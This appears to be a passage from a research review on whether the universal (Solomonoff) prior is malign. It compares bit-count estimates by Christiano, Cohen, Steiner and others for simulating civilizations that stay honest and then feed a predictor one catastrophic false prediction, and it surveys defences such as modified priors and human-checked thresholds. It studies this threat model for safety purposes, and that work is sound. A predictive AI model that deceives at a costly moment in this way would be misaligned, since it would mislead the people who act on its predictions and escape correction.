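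| Probability given to the wrong bit | Bits used per error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3 |
| 99.9999999% | 30 | 1 |

Hutter also gives a limit on future errors that doesn't involve odds. After n observations, the expected future error, measured slightly differently, is at most (K(μ | x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant. K(μ | x) is the number of bits needed to describe the true distribution to someone who already has the data. His example is a sequence that repeats one image, which takes a million bits to describe. The limit on total error allows almost a million errors, but after a single image the limit on future errors allows only a few.

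A long video also contains a lot of information about where the camera is, so K(μ | x) could be much smaller than H. That would require a short rule for getting from the video to the honest program. The obvious rule, taking the shortest program that outputs x, may well give the malign program if the malign side is ahead.

### One error at a costly moment

None of these limits controls when the errors happen. Hutter notes that they "give no guarantee on the next instance". The only limit he could derive for a single prediction, without further assumptions about the data, is weak. For a computable sequence, the probability of the wrong bit at position n is at most a constant times 2^(2Km − K(n)), where Km is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data so far. If Km is 1,000, the limit is uninformative until K(n) exceeds about 2,000 bits, which takes more than 2^1,900 observations,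 compared with about 2^59 seconds since the Big Bang.

The civilization may need only one error. In the sealed-room example from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, the person's conclusion after a year is a long text, which the inductor has to predict one bit at a time without seeing any of the true bits. If the first bit is wrong, the inductor predicts the second bit as if the wrong bit were correct, and so on. The honest hypothesis gave the first wrong bit no probability, so it no longer affects the predictions, and the civilization can determine the whole conclusion.

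Under the limit on total error, this counts as a single mistake. When the true conclusion arrives a year later, its first bit contradicts the malign hypothesis, and conditioning removes that hypothesis. By then people have acted on the false conclusion. If their actions stop the person from ever finishing, the true conclusion never arrives and the malign hypothesis keeps its weight.

### Whether enough data removes the influence

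A commenter under Xu's post thought the guarantees were strong evidence that the malign-prior argument was wrong. The commenter argued that a civilization can't gain in the long run by specializing, as Xu suggested, in the worlds it cares about. Given enough data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so a civilization that uses its influence in such a world eventually loses that influence. In the commenter's view, people could therefore solve the problem by giving the inductor enough data before asking it for anything. The commenter admitted that nobody can know how much data is enough, because the guarantee contains an uncomputable constant.

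This is correct in the limit. There are fewer than 2^H programs shorter than the honest one, and each of them either matches the data forever or mispredicts a bit at some position. After the last of these positions, no shorter program can mislead anyone. But that position could be extremely late, because the latest position that a program of a given length can specify grows faster than any computable function of that length.

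Collecting more data also doesn't help against a civilization that is waiting for a particular decision. If people delay the decision for a century and keep recording data, the civilization can see this in its simulation, so it waits too, and the odds are the same after the century as before.

The commenter also pointed out that the guarantees cover only computable worlds, and a world whose events depend on an uncomputable inductor's predictions isn't computable. AIXI, an idealized agent that uses universal induction to choose its actions, faces such a world because its actions affect its later data. One can even describe a world that runs a copy of the inductor and always does the opposite of what the inductor predicts. The commenter concluded that universal induction is malign only in environments like these, where theorists already knew it fails. In the commenter's view, a better theory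 of predictors that are part of the world they predict should therefore remove the problem.

Someone replied that two conditions seem to be enough for malign behaviour: people make some important decisions without getting feedback on them, and the civilization can recognize which ones. The civilization can then be honest everywhere else. The same person didn't see how a better theory of self-reference would help, because an inductor based on a reflective oracle seemed to have the same problem.

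The reply seems right. The civilization has a motive only if people act on the prediction, so the worlds it cares about tend to be the ones where the guarantees fail. But even if the guarantees held, they would allow the one harmful error.

The commenter agreed that feedback was closer to the central issue, but saw that issue as a question of what people know. On this view, if people know the right answers for every kind of decision that a civilization could recognize, they can include such cases in the data and remove the malign hypotheses in advance. The reply was that people would also have to find the relevant cases before they come up. If they can't, and a mistake would be catastrophic, they might have no chance to learn from the first such case.

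### Low stakes and catastrophic decisions

In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano faced a similar question about whether the civilization is powerless if the inductor's users are willing to wait for enough camera frames, since it can't fake observations forever. He answered that it depends on the decisions people have to make. If they ever face one where a wrong prediction would be catastrophic, the civilization can predict accurately until then. He thought waiting was probably easier for the civilization than collecting more data was for the users.

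If the stakes are always low, the civilization never gets such an opportunity. It loses probability each time it does harm, which keeps the total harm within a reasonable limit. With a lead of 30 bits, for example, it can make the wrong bit the more likely one at most 30 times. If people always act on the more likely bit and no mistake costs them more than $100, they lose at most $3,000.

This calculation assumes that people learn the true bit before they act on the next prediction. If they ask for a thousand predictions and act on all of them before learning any of the true bits, the malign hypothesis can get all thousand wrong, and they can lose up to $100,000. Small decisions are therefore safe in this sense only if people make them one at a time and check each result before making the next.

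## Whether honest hypotheses can make the same saving

A civilization saves bits by ignoring every place where nobody makes an important prediction. The honest hypothesis can't do this, because it has to pick out one particular sensor from the whole universe. But a different program with no civilization behind it could make the same saving. It would search possible universes for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, pick one of these people at random, and output their data. After x, it would continue with what the sensor really records.

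Cohen described such a program in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. If that program is short enough, it outweighs the malign hypothesis, even for an inductor whose own honest program is far too long to do so.

### Why the camera drops out of the comparison

Cohen added up the bits for each side. The civilization needs some bits to exist and to get its string into the output, plus the bits that specify the camera, minus those it saves by considering only important data. The direct program needs some bits to describe which data are important (which Cohen at first left out and added in a later comment), plus the same bits for the camera, minus the same saving. The camera and the saving appear on both sides, so they cancel.

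The odds formula gives the same result. Let D be the length of the direct program, and suppose that it picks each inductor as often as the civilization does. Its weight on x is 2^−D × q(x), so

odds of malign to direct = 2^(D−L) × c

This version of the formula does not come from the exchange. It no longer includes q(x), the probability of choosing the right data, because both programs need the same number of bits to identify x, whether that number is 20 or 2,000.

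In the earlier example of a civilization that searches all universes, the honest program took 1,000 bits. The civilization took 200 bits, plus 420 to choose our inductor, for a total of 620. A direct program of 150 bits, plus the same 420, would total 570, which is 50 bits shorter than the civilization's total. If the direct program were 250 bits long, its total would be 50 bits longer than the civilization's. The honest program's length of 1,000 bits makes little difference in either case.

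Christiano had already accepted part of this. In an exchange with another critic, he wrote that the intended model is realistically also something like "find important bitstrings that someone is trying to predict". But he thought that specifying this rule would have to take very few bits for the model to compete, whereas the civilizations would select the bitstrings in the best possible way without anyone having to define how.

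Since q(x) cancels at every inductor, the comparison has the same result at all of them. Christiano concluded that if a channel controlled by civilizations is more probable than the rule "sample an important prediction", the civilizations control every important prediction. If the channel is less probable, they might control some, but only a tiny fraction unless the two probabilities are very close.

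A civilization could try to save bits over the direct program by choosing its target from a shorter list. If it keeps only one target in 128, it saves 7 bits on each of those, but any given inductor then has about a 99% chance of not being targeted. Cohen pointed out that different civilizations might keep different targets. Each inductor would then be on about 1% of the lists, and having so few civilizations aim at it would cancel the 7-bit saving. He made a similar point about a civilization in a world like ours, which could use its knowledge of that world to aim better. He expected that its program would need as many bits to specify such a world as the better aim saves.

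### Describing an important prediction

In his 2016 post, Christiano thought that competitors that narrow the prior without a civilization would be too long. Such a program has to describe the universal prior in the prior's own language. This requires an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and he expected even a simple interpreter to be far more complicated than the simplest universes in the same language.

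Cohen answered that the civilizations face this overhead too, because an advanced civilization can only live in a universe with the machinery for universal computation. He therefore expected universes that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organize themselves into simple life. The narrowing seemed to him a simple computation, since Christiano had described it briefly. He acknowledged that intuitions about this can reasonably differ.

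This only partly answers the objection. A universe that can run any program still needs something to start the right one. A civilization writes the search program because it wants the result, so the search adds nothing to L. Without a civilization, the program or the starting conditions have to contain the search. The direct program therefore needs extra bits for the interpreter and the definition of importance, but the malign hypothesis needs bits for life, a motive and an output channel.

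Cohen reduced the disagreement to which of two descriptions of the narrowed prior is shorter. The narrowed prior is the distribution that remains after dropping everything unimportant. The first description states the rule directly, which is to keep only the strings that matter to people making important decisions. The second describes the prior as something that civilizations sometimes output, and it takes bits to specify which times those are. If the first is shorter, then most of the weight on x belongs to programs that will not deviate.

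Christiano suspected that Cohen was underrating two further savings. A civilization can concentrate on inductors whose prior favours its own universe, and it can weight possible worlds by a better prior than one based on an arbitrary programming language. Cohen had been assuming that the civilizations got the better prior without any added complexity. He replied that it wouldn't be complicated to build the direct program on the better prior too.

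### Cohen's estimates

Cohen then estimated a range for each part, giving 50% confidence intervals for what his estimate would be after an hour of thinking and writing. He left out the bits needed to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints only 0s, because they would be the same on both sides.

| Requirement | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilization emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
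| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilization makes a good guess at the output channel | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| It decides to output the narrowed prior | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Malign total** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct program** | **30** | **18–100** |

On these estimates the direct program leads by 66 bits, or by 51 after the revision. A 51-bit lead means odds of about 2 × 10^15 to 1. But the ranges are wide enough that the civilization could lead instead. If every malign requirement were at the low end of its revised range, they would total 44 bits, 56 fewer than a 100-bit direct program. Cohen said that the ranges are fairly correlated. If the direct program tends to be long when the malign requirements are high, then a long direct program with low malign requirements is less likely than the separate ranges suggest.

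None of the 96 bits specifies x. Only the 15 bits for deciding to output the narrowed prior concern the data, and they measure how rarely a civilization makes that choice. Once it has decided, searching for inductors and copying their data add no bits. The direct program uses nearly all of its 30 bits to identify the data, because it does little else. Identifying the data is therefore the only task for which the civilization needs fewer bits. It needs more bits in total because Cohen thinks that getting a civilization with a usable channel takes 76 bits, or 61 after the revision.

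Christiano's own estimate of 20 to 30 bits for the civilizations makes the comparison much closer. At 20 bits, they would need 10 fewer bits than Cohen's direct program, and at 30 they would need the same number. With Xu's 128 bits for the Game of Life, they would need 98 more, before any allowance for motive.

Christiano also questioned the motive estimates. The two decisions together take 20 bits, so only about one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior. He found this surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, since it depends on how much a civilization gives up by trying. He didn't see why Cohen had split the motive in two. Cohen explained that some civilizations might match the data only to keep their own simulation running. His 5 bits for this distinction meant that 31 out of 32 attempts to influence the output would be attempts to survive.

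In his exchange with the other critic, Christiano argued that if so few civilizations tried that the prior was benign, one that did try would gain a lot of influence. More would then try, until most of the weight was malign and there was little left to gain. But this assumes that a civilization that tries will outweigh the honest programs. If Cohen's direct program is shorter than the malign ones, a civilization gains almost nothing by trying, even with no competitors.

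### The output channel

The largest entry in Cohen's table is for guessing the output channel, which he estimated at 40 bits. That was already a large concession, because he had argued that inhabitants can't observe which rule writes the output and had calculated 127 bits for a small machine.

Cohen also thought that conspicuous places are poor guesses. If the inhabitants assume that their machine has a lot of weight after conditioning, they should conclude that it is probably one of the simplest machines that produce its output. He argued that if the output came from a simple spot in their universe, a much simpler machine could probably have produced it. They should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complex features of their world. Controlling these features would take a lot of resources, and the rest of their society would care about them too.

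Christiano's civilization doesn't assume that its machine already has a lot of weight. It lives in many machines with the same physics and different output rules, and it only has to make some of them output the right string. Most rules are impossible to control, so it ignores them and writes to many of the others at once. It could:

- arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern
- build a quadrillion cameras
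- make its string the one that some recording procedure finds most often
- control the region where the starting pattern was, if its universe began with a small pattern on an otherwise empty grid.

He expected more rules to read that region than any distant one. The civilization's main disadvantage is that it lives later in history than the people with the camera, in a universe with more going on, so a rule that looks for interesting structures has more to sort through. He thought this effect was tiny.

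Cohen eventually agreed that the inhabitants know the output probably has a short description given their world, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in that world makes the string more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this would give them extremely limited control.

Christiano seems right that a civilization can do better than a random guess among all rules. But he was mostly comparing its channels with a camera, and the civilization also has to beat the direct program. In his made-up example, a given camera takes 1,000 bits and a controllable channel takes 600, so the civilization has a 400-bit lead over a program that reads the camera. The direct program doesn't read the camera by its location, and Cohen puts its length at 30 bits. A civilization that needed 600 bits for its channel would lose to the direct program by at least 570 bits. To win, it needs a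 channel that takes very few bits in absolute terms, which is what Christiano originally expected.

Cohen later lowered his estimate to 25 bits. He said he might have given 1 or 5 bits for some meanings of "controllable". But the output rule also has to turn the civilization's signal into bits the way the civilization expects.

### Searching for deliberate messages

Christiano challenged Cohen to find a plausible rule that outputs the bits from a camera and has no simpler counterpart that a civilization could control. The direct program is a candidate. It avoids most of the entries in Cohen's table by searching many universes for the right kind of place, so Christiano suggested a malign program that also searches this way. It looks for a pattern that civilizations can make on purpose, such as a huge beacon, instead of looking for important predictors. It then outputs the string written there.

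This replaces the bits needed to specify a civilization, a late start and a channel with the bits needed to specify one search. It also avoids most of the bits for deciding to take part, because a pattern that rarely occurs naturally appears mostly where a civilization chose to make it. Christiano thought it extremely likely that such a pattern would be easier to describe than an important predictor.

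Cohen agreed that the search would save a lot of bits compared with his first three entries. But he thought the program would also have to convert a physical object into a string of bits and, if a civilization builds several beacons, combine them or decide which one takes precedence. Looking for beacons also seemed to him very similar to looking for important predictors, especially since the important worlds are probably the ones with civilizations in them.

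Cohen warned against assuming that the search for beacons is shorter merely because it is less specific. A narrower category can have a shorter description. "Primes" is probably simpler than "numbers with less than 6 factors", although every prime has fewer than six factors.

His very preliminary view was that the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He didn't say which one is shorter. The table assumes that the direct program takes 30 bits and shows the civilization's lead in each case. The first set of results counts only Cohen's 5 bits for the decision to deviate, and the second keeps all 20 bits for motive. (This calculation isn't from the exchange.)

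| Search for beacons, compared with the direct program | Malign lead with 5 bits for motive | Malign lead with 20 bits for motive |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bits shorter | +10 | −5 |
| 8 bits shorter | +3 | −12 |
| Same length | −5 | −20 |
| 8 bits longer | −13 | −28 |
| 15 bits longer | −20 | −35 |

Most of the 51-bit gap is gone. The result now depends on differences of 10 or 20 bits between two programs that nobody has written, so it could go either way. Christiano's version has the better case if a beacon can be very simple, such as the brightest object in a universe. But a simple pattern is also more likely to occur naturally, in which case the program outputs noise most of the time.

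### Steiner's estimates

Charlie Steiner, who wrote one of the posts listed on *Malign Prior Arguments*, made his own estimates in 2022. He at first thought the prior wasn't particularly malign, because there were too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. The estimates changed his mind, and he gave his conclusion a probability of about 85%.

Steiner divided the honest program into three parts. The first describes our universe and might take a few hundred bits. The second describes the observer and how to read its data. It might take up to a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or about 10^8 for a human, based on the functional part of human DNA. The third picks out this observer from all the similar ones in the universe. Steiner expected this part to be large, because a quantum multiverse contains versions of a person with different memories.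 He noted that listening to a Geiger counter for a few years would supply 10^8 bits of difference.

The malign program must also specify a universe and a way to read from it, which Steiner guessed takes about as many bits as it does for the honest program, or slightly fewer. It then has to pick our universe from all possible ones, and our observer from everyone in it who uses universal induction. If only one person in our universe ever uses universal induction, the last step takes almost no bits and the malign program is shorter. If every similar observer uses it, the malign program saves nothing at that step and is longer because it has to specify two universes. Even then, Steiner thought a civilization could easily pick out someone unusual, such as the first person to use universal induction for a crucial decision.

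Most of the 10^8 bits in this comparison should cancel. The clicks of a Geiger counter are random, and a civilization has to match them just as the honest program does, so those bits can't give it an advantage. The remaining bits specify the observer's position. A commenter estimated that the observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes and is about 10^62 Planck intervals old, using the smallest units of volume and time that physicists normally consider. Specifying one place then takes about 615 bits and one moment about 206, for a total of about 821. That is roughly as large as the pointers in the earlier examples, and far smaller than 10^8.

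Steiner also didn't consider a direct program, which in his accounting would pick our universe and then one of the people who use induction, exactly as the civilization does. His estimates therefore support the claim that a civilization can beat a program that reads one sensor, but they aren't evidence against Cohen.

A commenter on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* saw a defence in Steiner's result. If people make enough copies of the inductor, picking out one user among all users becomes as hard as picking out one observer among all observers. This works only if the civilization can't tell the copies apart by importance. A million extra inductors that forecast the weather don't protect the one that decides whether to go to war, because the civilization can ignore the weather inductors.

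Matolcsi gives no estimates in bits. He considers it basically irrelevant whether civilizations can arise in very simple programs or control simple output channels, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. Under a universal prior, this argument gives up the simplicity that the malign hypothesis started with, and extra simulations add no weight unless they make the pointer shorter. The argument works better for a reasoner that directly estimates how many simulations there are. Such a reasoner can also make the civilization's saving itself by weighting its own decisions by importance, as Matolcsi suggests.

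### Changing the prior

So far the prior has been fixed, and the direct program could get the saving only if it happened to be short. People could instead design the prior so that honest hypotheses get the saving too. Wyeth thinks it is a mistake for the universal prior to give no extra weight to places that contain a predictor, and several proposals are meant to correct this.

In a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested a way to make honest hypotheses simpler too. Referring to the inductor's own source code would add very little to a hypothesis's complexity. A program could then locate the sensor by searching spacetime for where this code is running, which would make the pointer much simpler. She also suggested doing the same for models of physics, or even for the bridge rules that connect physics to observations.

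To illustrate, suppose that a rule for finding the code takes 50 bits, and the code runs in about a thousand places, so that choosing one takes 10 more. The honest program in the earlier example drops from 1,000 bits to 460, which beats the civilization's 620. But a malign program can refer to the code too. It could write the code into the simulated universe for the civilization to read. If no other universe runs the same code, the civilization would need only 10 bits to choose its target instead of 420, and would be ahead again with a little over 210. (These numbers aren't from Kosoy's comment.)

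The direct program gains more because it can search all universes for the code and no longer needs a definition of an important prediction. If the search takes 100 bits, for example, the direct program needs about 110 in total, which is fewer than the civilization needs.

The code also runs in any simulation that contains a copy of the inductor, so the search may pick a copy whose data a civilization controls. Taylor had found that simulated copies of Earth and zoo planets can mislead the naturalized inductor in the same way. A direct program that looks for important predictors has the same weakness unless its definition excludes the copies.

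Taylor considered weighting each inductor by how much of the universe its decisions affect. A natural Earth has more influence than a zoo, so this would favour the real inductor. But it requires a measure, chosen in advance, of which parts of the universe matter. If the measure wrongly treats some worthless region of space as valuable, the aliens can give that region to their zoos. Taylor thought it would be very hard to get the measure right before doing any induction, and both Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about it.

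Kosoy replied that nobody needs to write the measure by hand. An agent that cares about consequences and has the right goals will act as if it is on the real Earth, because its actions matter most there. She added that this only moves the problem to the agent's goals, which it may have to learn by observing a human teacher. Aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt the goals it learns.

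In a later exchange with Christiano, Kosoy proposed a prior with two parts. The usual universal prior supplies the physics, and a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, turns the output of the physics into observations. The automaton's size is drawn from a distribution that allows very large machines, and its states are connected at random. A complicated bridge rule then carries little penalty as long as it is easy to compute, so a civilization gains little by making the bridge rule shorter.

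Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with it. A hypothesis might use a giant universe that performs every possible computation, and rely on the bridge rule to pick out the right one. Kosoy calculated that this would incur a larger penalty than specifying the program directly. Picking out a program of n bits takes a particular arrangement of roughly n states, and a random automaton with m states contains that arrangement with a probability of about m^−n. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, the penalty is about 1,000 bits, compared with 100 bits for the program itself under the universal prior.

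Even so, Christiano was wary of trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit anything the designers missed. He preferred an inductor that can infer whatever a civilization inside one of its hypotheses would infer. If the civilization realizes that some decisions matter more than others, the inductor should infer this too and give those decisions more weight. Kosoy thought many errors in a prior would be harmless. An error that favours some kind of universe also favours attackers who evolved there, and those attackers would tend to share the error and aim at the wrong targets.

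Kosoy, in a comment on Taylor's post, suggests that the correct hypothesis only needs to reach roughly the same probability as the malign ones, as long as the system then handles the remaining uncertainty safely. For example, a system could act only when every hypothesis above some minimum probability agrees, and ask a person otherwise. Each time the person settles a disagreement, the malign hypotheses lose weight.

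In another discussion, Kosoy argued that a theory without bridge rules would remove the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage and make such thresholds usable. Her opponent replied that thresholds fail once the malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the honest hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of them. The largest malign lead in the table of searches is 10 bits, well within this margin. But Christiano told Kosoy that he gave significant probability to a malign advantage of 2^100 or more, which is at least 100 bits and far outside the margin.

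He also expected efficient prediction methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time. A system that had to keep considering the honest hypothesis too would need more computation, by a factor equal to the malign hypothesis's advantage, or about a billion if that advantage is 30 bits.
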